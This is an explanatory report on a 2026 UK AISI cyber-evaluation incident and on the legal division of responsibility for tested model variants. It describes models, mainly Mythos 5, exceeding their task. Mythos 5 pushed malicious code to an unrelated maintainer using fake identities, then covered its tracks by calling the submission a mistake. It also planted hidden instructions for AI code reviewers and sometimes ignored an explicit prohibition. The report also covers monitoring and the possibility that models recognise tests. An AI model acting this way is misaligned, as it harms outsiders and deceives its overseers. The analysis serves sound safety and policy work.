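Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI models that UK AISI was testing took harmful action against real people and organisations on the internet. Nobody stole weights, and the models did not break out of their sandbox. Even a perfect custody ledger would have shown nothing wrong, because an approved tester was using the models for an approved kind of test.

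### The conditions of the test

AISI's *Incident Report*, released on 4 August, describes an exercise that compared an established cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with a new one. Each model had to find a protected piece of data inside the range, working on its own over many steps. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Virtual machines separated the models from the institute's other systems.

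The institute deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which it could do as a trusted tester. It also gave the models open internet access, partly so they could download tools. Both choices were common in the field, but the institute already used finer network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges.

The institute says the models are not commercially available in the configurations it tested. For Mythos 5, the tested and available configurations may differ only slightly. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies this model to invited organisations without the classifiers built into its general-release model, Fable 5.

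### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In ten of the 122 runs, a model did something on the live internet that went beyond the test. The institute counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs (about 21% of its runs), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run (about 3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

These rates are rough, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

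Most of the actions were part of one attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target uses. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. The model then submitted a malicious change to a GitHub project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

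An outside developer examined the change and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 passed the problem off as an honest mistake, edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and tried to add the malicious code again, but the maintainer never accepted the code.

Anthropic later examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of them the model tried to plant hidden instructions for AI tools that review code. It also put up a fake payment page, uploaded malware to a file-sharing service and tried to log in to a real developer's account.

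AISI found no resulting harm, although it said some actions had a limited effect in the real world. It also admitted that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier.

### Detection, containment and notice

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious submission. The team stopped all related tests and disabled staff access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

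The response to the alert was fast, but the first unsanctioned actions dated from 25 July. The institute had no system designed to monitor evaluations as they ran. XenoSpectrum reports that the supply-chain attack continued until the model reached its token limit, so the shutdown may have come too late to interrupt it.

Before going public, the institute told GitHub about the incident and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. The institute also contacted other affected parties. It scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, iTnews reported.

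The institute published its account a week after the discovery, before it knew why the models had behaved as they did. This let other evaluators check their own network settings without waiting for a full investigation. The Record reported that this and similar disclosures had raised questions about liability, disclosure standards and containment across the industry.

In its first response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to test AI agents safely. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had attributed this incident and the similar ones at its evaluation partner to a failure of operational security and two faults in its models. The faults were motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons its way to a convenient conclusion,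 and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic said it had already described both faults in earlier system cards, the documents developers publish about new models. It said it had since improved its own containment and monitoring and developed practices for outside evaluators. OpenAI worked with the institute on the investigation but does not appear to have published a separate analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions.

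The institute and Anthropic both planned an independent review by METR. In late October, the institute was sharing transcripts and access with METR, but METR does not appear to have published any findings. The main public accounts therefore come from the organisation that ran the test and the company that made the model.

The transcripts needed their own custody rules. The institute and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read them in full, while a larger group could see only redacted versions.

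### The replay with a real target

In the original run, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to see them that way, the incident could be mostly a misunderstanding caused by a confusing test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by UK AISI staff, examines whether it did.

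The researchers started from the point at which Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change. On long tasks, the software around a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, to keep the text within the length the model can process. The researchers edited this summary, first removing wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, then adding as many as 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unconnected person and that the internet was real.

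Mythos 5 then resumed the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the results of its actions, so nothing the model did could reach anyone. The researchers ran this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

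An explicit prohibition therefore worked most of the time, while facts about the target made almost no difference. In the original test, the institute had not told the models to avoid social engineering (manipulating people) or to limit their use of the internet. Clear instructions would probably have helped, but they could not be relied on to contain the models, since the prohibition still failed in three runs out of 25.

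When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. In about nine out of ten answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes treated the 2026 date as evidence of a simulation. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

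Järviniemi and colleagues consider this evidence of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they didn't have enough information about the training to test this.

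The replay was limited because the researchers relied on the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reveal what produced its behaviour. The replay also began when the attack was already under way. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of the October findings, models attacked less if they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun.

Other models had similar problems. In the main comparison of seven models, all except Anthropic's Opus 5.5 often continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

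The institute also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how widespread the behaviour was. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts at a hacking challenge, and the cyber classifiers were again off.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for not going ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
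| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model might have overcome the obstacles that stopped GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning correctly identified the results of its actions as fabricated, and it might behave differently on the real internet.

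### Where UK AISI and Anthropic differ

The institute and Anthropic both published their analyses on 23 October. According to XenoSpectrum, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they compared and newer models much less so, but disagreed about why. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed. The institute said the newer models might simply have recognised that they were being tested.

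Anthropic has an interest in showing that its training works, but evidence also supports the institute's caution. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the simulated runs, while newer Anthropic models raised it far more often. The experiments can't establish whether newer models score better because of their training or because they suspect a test, so an evaluator shouldn't relax its containment because a newer model scores well.

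The accounts also differ on whether any model attacked the test machines. In August, AISI said that no agent had tried to break out of the sandbox or attack its systems. XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic found six runs in which Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. Both could be true if the model was already using that computer inside the sandbox.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute acknowledged that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

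### New safeguards and unfinished work

In August, the UK AI Security Institute promised to make three changes before resuming its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it reported that it had made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency.

The first change was tighter control of internet access, which staff must now justify for each test. Anthropic confirmed in its October analysis that access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber testing. The second change was monitoring that can flag or block an out-of-scope action as it happens. The third was a review of how the institute designs its tests, with added checks that each task is correctly specified and that a model can solve it by the intended route.

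The institute described this as the first phase of the work and resumed most of its evaluations. In late October, it was still expanding its security work and trying to make its simulations more realistic. Realism matters more now that models have less access to the real internet. A test on a closed network may underestimate what an attacker could do, and a model that notices that its environment is artificial may behave differently.

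The institute still switches classifiers off when it needs to measure a model's full ability, as it did for its December report on OpenAI's Astra models.

### Who controlled each cause

The developers supplied the models, but UK AISI chose most of the conditions that let them reach outsiders.

| Cause | Who controlled it | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's conduct | Developer, through training | The models, mainly Mythos 5, pursued the task by acting against real people |
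| Classifier setting | Developer, which allowed the change, and UK AISI, which made it | Filters that might have blocked some of the actions were off |
| Network | UK AISI | Open internet access let the models reach outsiders |
| Task design | UK AISI | Some instructions put the intended solution off limits, and none prohibited manipulating people |
| Monitoring | UK AISI, and the developer if it hosted the model | Nobody was watching the runs as they happened |

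The faulty instructions clearly contributed to the misbehaviour. According to XenoSpectrum, they prohibited access to the network Mythos 5 needed for the intended solution in ten runs, and in seven of these the model tried to attack that network anyway. (These are not the same ten runs as the ten with unsanctioned actions on the internet.) But impossible tasks are only part of the explanation, because Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed.

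Of the five causes, the network setting is the only one whose correction would certainly have prevented all 19 actions, since they all took place on the live internet. The incidents at Anthropic's evaluation partner support this, since the models there also had internet access, though by accident. AISI (2026) rightly concluded in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

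Whoever runs the test therefore has most of the responsibility for containment. But the developer decides whether to allow a test without classifiers, and it usually knows more about how the model behaves. Anthropic could have required a closed network or a plan for monitoring the runs before giving permission.

Monitoring has to cover a model's actions as well as what it writes. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning presented its actions as acceptable. At UK AISI, unusual network traffic triggered the alert that exposed the attack, and that traffic looked suspicious regardless of the model's reasoning.

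## Legal and contractual responsibility after a transfer

UK AISI and Anthropic each controlled some of the causes of the July incident, but no statute divides responsibility between a developer and an evaluator after a variant is transferred. If the attack had damaged someone's software, the owner would have had to work out whom to sue, in which country and on what grounds.

### Four senses of "answers for"

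Whoever is responsible for a variant may have one or more of four duties. The duty to prevent harm requires precautions, such as encrypting the weights or blocking internet access. The duty to report requires telling a regulator, the other party or the victims when something goes wrong. The duty to compensate requires paying for the damage. The duty of public accountability requires explaining to a legislature, a court or the public what happened, whether or not any money is owed.

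When something goes wrong, different people may have to report it, explain it and pay for it. A developer may have to report a leak it did nothing to cause, and a minister may have to explain a loss that a contractor's insurer pays for.

Three cases show how much the law leaves unsettled about responsibility after a transfer. In the leak case, a developer makes a helpful-only model and an evaluator loses a copy. In the fine-tuning case, an evaluator trains its own variant, which harms outsiders during a test. In the onward-transfer case, a government institute passes its copy to a second agency, which misuses it.

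### The European Commission's power to test

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties for large models on "providers", who develop a model and place it on the EU market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, providers of models marketed before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

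Under the European Commission's *Article 92* (consolidated text of 27 July 2026), the EU's AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance when the provider's documents aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can fine a provider that refuses access.

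Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, access may include the weights, the machines that host the model and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The provider must remove "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Refusals could well count as such a constraint, although the regulation does not mention helpful-only models by name.

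The Commission may also make the provider switch off any logging of the tests. It should then keep its own logs, because the provider would have no evidence if an expert misused the model.

Experts must protect confidential information. The Commission must look at their security arrangements before appointing them, and it can dismiss an expert who doesn't protect the information adequately. But the regulation sets no minimum security level and doesn't require a register of copies. Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to delete data they no longer need, and the regulation extends this duty to the experts. "Data" probably includes a copy of the weights, but no court has decided this.

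Dismissing an expert who leaked a variant would not compensate the victims. The EU's founding treaties require the EU to pay for damage that its institutions or staff cause in their work, so a victim would have to show that the expert's mistake was legally attributable to the Commission.

The AI Office may rarely use these powers. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when discussions fail.

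### The developer's duties under the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk must protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to do this, and a provider that signs and follows it can prove compliance more easily.

The code normally requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. The main exceptions are for a model at least as safe as one already assessed, and for a signatory that has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The signatory is responsible for giving the evaluator suitable access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define such access in practical terms.

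Under the code's security terms, a signatory must protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, unless a more capable model is already available for anyone to download. The code's measures for unreleased weights include an internal register of every device and location that stores them. The duty to protect the weights doesn't end when a developer sends a copy to an evaluator, so the developer has good reason to keep tracking that copy.

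The code sets a deadline for the first incident report to the AI Office, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

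In the leak case, the developer has to report within five days of finding out. The evaluator has no obligations to the AI Office under the code, even though the evaluator will usually learn of the leak first.

A helpful-only variant falls under these duties only if it counts as the provider's model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that it does. They treat everything that a provider, or someone acting for it, develops from the main training run onwards as one model. A helpful-only variant would then be legally the same model as the public one, although it behaves very differently.

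The Act applies less clearly to variants tested before release. Under Recital 25, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Act does not apply to product testing before a model reaches the market. But a provider must sometimes notify the Commission of a model before its training has finished, so some duties begin before release. No court has decided whether the security duty is one of them.

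### The one-third threshold

An evaluator that fine-tunes a model might become the provider of the modified model and take on a provider's duties. According to the guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

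Suppose a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with one trillion weights. An evaluator would cross the threshold at 1 × 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per weight for each token of text. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would then take

6 × 10¹² × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or about one part in 167,000 of the threshold. To reach it, the evaluator would have to train on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

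If the evaluator doesn't know how much compute the developer used and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The example is still more than 50,000 times too small to meet that threshold.

The Commission wanted the threshold to spare ordinary businesses that adapt a model for their own use. It is a poor measure of danger, because fine-tuning far below it can restore hazardous knowledge, as Che and colleagues found.

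In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computing threshold with a review of the change's possible consequences. Under their test, a short round of training that created or greatly increased a risk could count as a substantial change. The European Commission's guidelines leave some room for this, because the one-third figure is only indicative and "systemic risk" is among the properties a change may alter. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* ties provider status to the one-third figure. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

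If the evaluator uses the developer's fine-tuning service, it is less clear who modified the model. According to the guidelines, control of the weights may be an important factor, so the developer might count as the modifier.

### Testers who never market a model

Computing power may not matter for most evaluators, because a provider is someone who both develops a model and places it on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. An institute that fine-tunes a model, tests it and deletes it has not supplied it to anyone.

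The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It is unclear whether a safety test for a government counts as "scientific research", but the tester would probably not need that exemption.

Commercial evaluators have a slightly weaker position. The guidelines count a model as marketed if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a service it sells. A firm that sells test reports arguably uses its fine-tuned variant this way. The variant is probably better understood as the thing under test than as a tool for providing the service, and the one-third threshold would protect the firm anyway. No court has ruled on this question either.

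In the fine-tuning case, the evaluator is almost certainly not a provider. The developer is, but the rule that treats later versions as the same model covers only work done by the developer or on its behalf. If the developer hired the evaluator, the variant may still legally be the developer's. If the evaluator acted independently, possibly nobody has a duty under the Act to protect the variant, even though it is more dangerous than the original model.

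Product liability law is unlikely to fill the gap. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software that enters the market after 9 December 2026. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a model should count as its "manufacturer" under the directive, and that this status should match provider status under the AI Act. But both laws are aimed at products that are supplied or put into commercial use, and an unreleased test variant normally is neither.

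### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders.

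A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. In the leak case, a developer could learn that thieves had its helpful-only model and have no duty under this definition to tell the state until someone was hurt or killed. The other listed incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, would rarely fit a leak either.

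The law doesn't cover evaluators unless they train frontier models themselves. Fine-tuning someone else's model doesn't make an evaluator a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, an enormous amount of computing.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed covered theft or accidental release of weights if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments that brought the law much closer to California's, so a leak that has injured nobody probably won't count in New York either.

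Neither statute lets victims sue for compensation. Britain has no comparable reporting law for frontier models, so a British evaluator's duty to report a leak comes mainly from its contract, unless the leak also involves something like personal data.

### Negligence

Anyone who wants compensation will usually have to rely on the ordinary law of negligence. In the United States and England, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused a kind of damage that the law recognises. No court in either country has applied these rules to a leaked or misbehaving test variant.

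US courts sometimes describe carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

B < P × L

Suppose that closing an evaluator's unnecessary internet connections would cost $50,000 and cut the annual chance of a $20 million loss from 2% to 1%. This would reduce the expected loss by $200,000 a year (0.01 × $20 million), so an evaluator that skipped the precaution would look careless. Courts rarely make this calculation, and nobody has reliable numbers for AI leaks. English judges weigh similar factors without a formula.

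A duty of care is harder to establish in the leak case because a criminal, rather than the evaluator, directly harms the victim. English law doesn't generally make people responsible for the crimes of strangers, but it makes exceptions for those who control a source of danger. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders damaged nearby boats after escaping while their supervisors slept. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the boat owners a duty of care. A victim would argue that a custodian of dangerous weights is in a similar position to the Home Office.

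The custodian would reply that the boat owners were nearby and easy to foresee, while a stolen model could hurt anyone anywhere. This objection is serious, and a court might find that the custodian owed a duty only to the developer, whose property it lost. US courts, however, are often more willing to hold a defendant liable for someone else's crime when the risk of that crime was the reason for taking precautions, as it is with theft here.

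Victims would also have to prove that the stolen variant made a difference. If the attacker could have done the same with a model that anyone can download, the leak didn't cause the harm. And both legal systems restrict claims for purely financial loss, so a company that lost sales during an attack might recover nothing.

The victim has an easier claim against the evaluator in the fine-tuning case, because no thief intervenes and the evaluator chose the task, the network and the monitoring. The developer could share the blame if it knew the underlying model tended to attack outsiders but didn't warn the evaluator.

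Some US claimants might argue for strict liability, which applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting even if the operator was careful. A court could compare testing a model that writes attack software to these activities. But courts tend to reserve strict liability for dangers that remain despite reasonable care, and an evaluator can make a test much safer by running it on a closed network.

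### Claims against governments

The US government can be sued only where it has agreed to be. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, its main consent to negligence suits, makes it liable for its employees' carelessness roughly as a private employer would be. Contractors do not count as employees, so if a contractor running a classified data centre lost a variant, anyone harmed as a result would normally have to sue the contractor.

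The Act also excludes "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve judgement about policy. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a family alleged that an agency had licensed a polio vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required. The Supreme Court let the claim continue, because officials have no discretion to skip a mandatory step.

Under this exclusion, the government would be fairly safe from lawsuits over CAISI's decision about how realistic a hacking test should be, but probably not over a failure to delete a copy by a date fixed in a binding rule. Clear custody rules would therefore make the government easier to sue, which gives officials a reason to prefer vague rules. No court has considered whether the exclusion covers AI testing.

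In the onward-transfer case, a US victim would sue the United States whichever federal agency was careless, so the agency's identity makes little difference. Deliberate misuse is harder to challenge because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes several intentional wrongs. An official who discloses a developer's trade secrets without authority may also commit a federal crime, but the official's criminal liability doesn't compensate the developer.

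Britain's Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the government liable for wrongs by its servants and agents broadly as if it were a private person. UK AISI is part of a government department, so a victim of one of its tests could sue the state in an English court. English law has no general equivalent of the American exclusion, although judges are wary of second-guessing policy. If the evidence were secret, the court could hear part of the case without the claimant present.

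An American harmed by a British government test would probably have to sue in the English courts. In 2017, a US appeals court dismissed a claim by a man in Maryland who accused Ethiopia of infecting his home computer with spyware. The court held that foreign states are immune from such claims unless the whole wrong took place in the United States, and Ethiopia had allegedly acted from abroad. A claim over a test agent that ran in London and attacked a computer in California could be dismissed for the same reason.

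### What a contract can settle

A developer and an evaluator can use their contract to settle much of what the law leaves unclear between them. But the contract binds only those who sign it, so it can't take away an injured outsider's claim.

| Term | What it should settle | What it can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Which tests the evaluator may run and whether it may fine-tune | Stop misuse that nobody detects |
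| Security standard | A named level, and who checks it before delivery | Keep up with new attacks unless someone updates it |
| Notice of breach | What counts as a breach, whom to call and within how many hours | Replace a report that the law requires |
| Onward transfer | Whose consent is necessary and what the recipient must sign | Bind an agency that never signed |
| Deletion | The date, the evidence, and every copy and descendant it covers | Prove that no other copy exists |
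| Indemnity | Who reimburses whom, for what and up to how much | Produce money that the promising party doesn't have |
| Insurance | The amount and the risks the policy must cover | Pay for events that the policy excludes |
| Good-faith testing | A promise not to sue or ban testers who keep to the agreed rules | Prevent claims by outsiders or prosecution |

The notice term should give the evaluator much less time than the law gives the developer. If the developer must report a theft of weights within five days of learning of it, an evaluator can investigate for four weeks before telling the developer without breaching the EU code, but the authorities then hear of the theft four weeks later. A 24-hour limit for the first notice, with details to follow, would be reasonable. The term should also cover near misses, since the July incident came close to causing harm but no damage was proven.

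The most effective contract term for onward transfers would keep the first recipient responsible for whatever the second does with the model, unless the developer has accepted the second as a custodian. An institute would then think carefully before sharing a copy. A government may refuse such a term for classified work, and the developer would then have to decide whether to supply a copy at all.

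An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, and its value depends on who makes it. A small non-profit evaluator could promise a developer $100 million but would be unable to pay it. US agencies have more money, but federal law generally stops them from accepting open-ended liabilities that Congress hasn't funded. Public Law 85-804 does allow some agencies to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks in defence work. It might cover a private laboratory that holds a dangerous variant for the government, though nobody has publicly used it for this purpose.

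Insurance helps with ordinary accidents but may not cover the worst cases. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude at least the most damaging state-backed attacks. An evaluator that holds a frontier variant should check this exclusion before relying on its policy.

Evaluators need protection for good-faith testing because they do things that would normally break a developer's terms, such as asking for weapon designs or trying to defeat safeguards. The protection should depend on whether they followed the agreed rules, not on the outcome. Otherwise a tester might hide a mistake for fear of being sued. The protection shouldn't cover gross carelessness, such as leaving the weights on a public server.

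Public examples of government agreements in this field are scarce. In November 2023, NIST invited companies and researchers to join an AI safety consortium and offered qualifying applicants a template for the cooperative research and development agreement they would have to sign (NIST, 2023). Under the federal law on such agreements, an agency can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but not money, and must protect its partners' trade secrets. NIST still requires such an agreement for the consortium, since renamed.

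The template shows how the US government handled confidentiality and joint research with many partners at once. CAISI tests unreleased models under a separate agreement, whose terms on deletion, misuse and liability remain private. A company could join the consortium without giving NIST any model.

### The division of duties in RUSI's table

The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues includes a table of security controls that could be a starting point for a contract. For each of seven risks, the table lists technical, procedural and contractual controls and who is responsible for them. Of the 21 entries, eight are the developer's responsibility, 13 are shared by the developer and the evaluator, and none is the evaluator's alone.

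This makes sense for access to a developer's servers, because only the developer can set up the accounts, limit what they can do and make them expire. Joint responsibility for breach notices also makes sense, because either side may discover a breach.

The table works much less well for an evaluator that holds the weights. It marks policies for storing and deleting transcripts as a joint responsibility, although the developer can't see the evaluator's disks. If both are responsible for deleting a file that only one of them can reach, each can blame the other if it isn't deleted. The table also has no row for tampering with a model, although the report gave write access its highest rating for that risk. It lists sandboxed fine-tuning only as a control against jailbreaks and assigns it to the developer.

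An evaluator with its own copy or variant of a model should be solely responsible for securing its machines, registering every model it trains, controlling the network during tests and confirming deletion. The developer could still check that the evaluator does these things, but checking is a separate task with its own named responsible party.

The table's contractual controls are more useful without modification. They include a security assessment before the evaluator gets access and a requirement to disclose dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. Hurel and colleagues also suggest liability waivers for good-faith research.

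### Three rules for dividing responsibility

Responsibility for a variant could fall on its maker, on its holder, or on each party for what it controlled. These rules give different results in the three cases.

| Rule | Evaluator leaks developer's variant | Evaluator's own variant causes harm | Second agency misuses variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The maker answers | Developer | Evaluator | Original maker |
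| The holder answers | Evaluator | Evaluator, or developer if it hosts the variant | Second agency |
| Each answers for what it controlled | Evaluator for its security, developer for choosing and checking the evaluator | Evaluator for the training and the test, developer for known faults it kept quiet about | Second agency for the misuse, first for the transfer, developer for any warning it ignored |

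Holding the developer responsible helps victims, because they can usually identify the developer and it can afford to pay. It would also encourage developers to choose testers carefully. But it would punish developers for break-ins at buildings they don't run and give evaluators less reason to spend money on good security. Developers might respond by refusing to make helpful-only models for outsiders. The rule is also unfair when one agency passes a model to another, because the developer may not even know that the second agency has a copy.

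Nuclear law offers a precedent for making the holder liable. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, the operator of a nuclear installation is liable for an accident even if a supplier's faulty part caused it, and must carry insurance. When nuclear material moves between operators, a written contract can set when liability passes. A victim therefore always has one party to claim from, and the recipient knows what liability it will assume before it accepts the material.

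Making whoever holds a variant responsible for it would work reasonably well for leaks if every holder were insured or state-backed, but many independent evaluators are neither. A developer could also hand a variant to a tester with poor security and no longer be responsible for it. If the developer instead hosted a variant that the evaluator had fine-tuned, the developer would be responsible for a test that the evaluator designed.

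Assigning responsibility according to control fits all three cases best and is closest to what courts already do. Under English law, a victim can often claim the full amount from any party liable for the same damage, and the court then divides the cost according to each party's responsibility. Suppose a leak causes £10 million of damage and a court puts 70% of the responsibility on the evaluator and 30% on the developer. If the victim collects everything from the developer, the developer is entitled to recover £7 million from the evaluator. If the evaluator has only £1 million, the developer pays £9 million instead of its £3 million share, and insurance would have to cover the £6 million difference.

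The rule's main weakness is that it needs evidence about who controlled what. Custody records can supply much of that evidence, and the contract could require a party that failed to keep the promised records to prove that it wasn't at fault. This would discourage gaps in the records more than a general duty to cooperate would.

Even good records may not identify the source of a leak if several holders have exact copies, because every copy has the same hash. The developer could make tiny, harmless changes to the weights of each copy before sending it out, so that every holder's file is different. A leaked copy would then be evidence of who had lost it, though a thief who suspected this might scramble the marks by altering the weights further.
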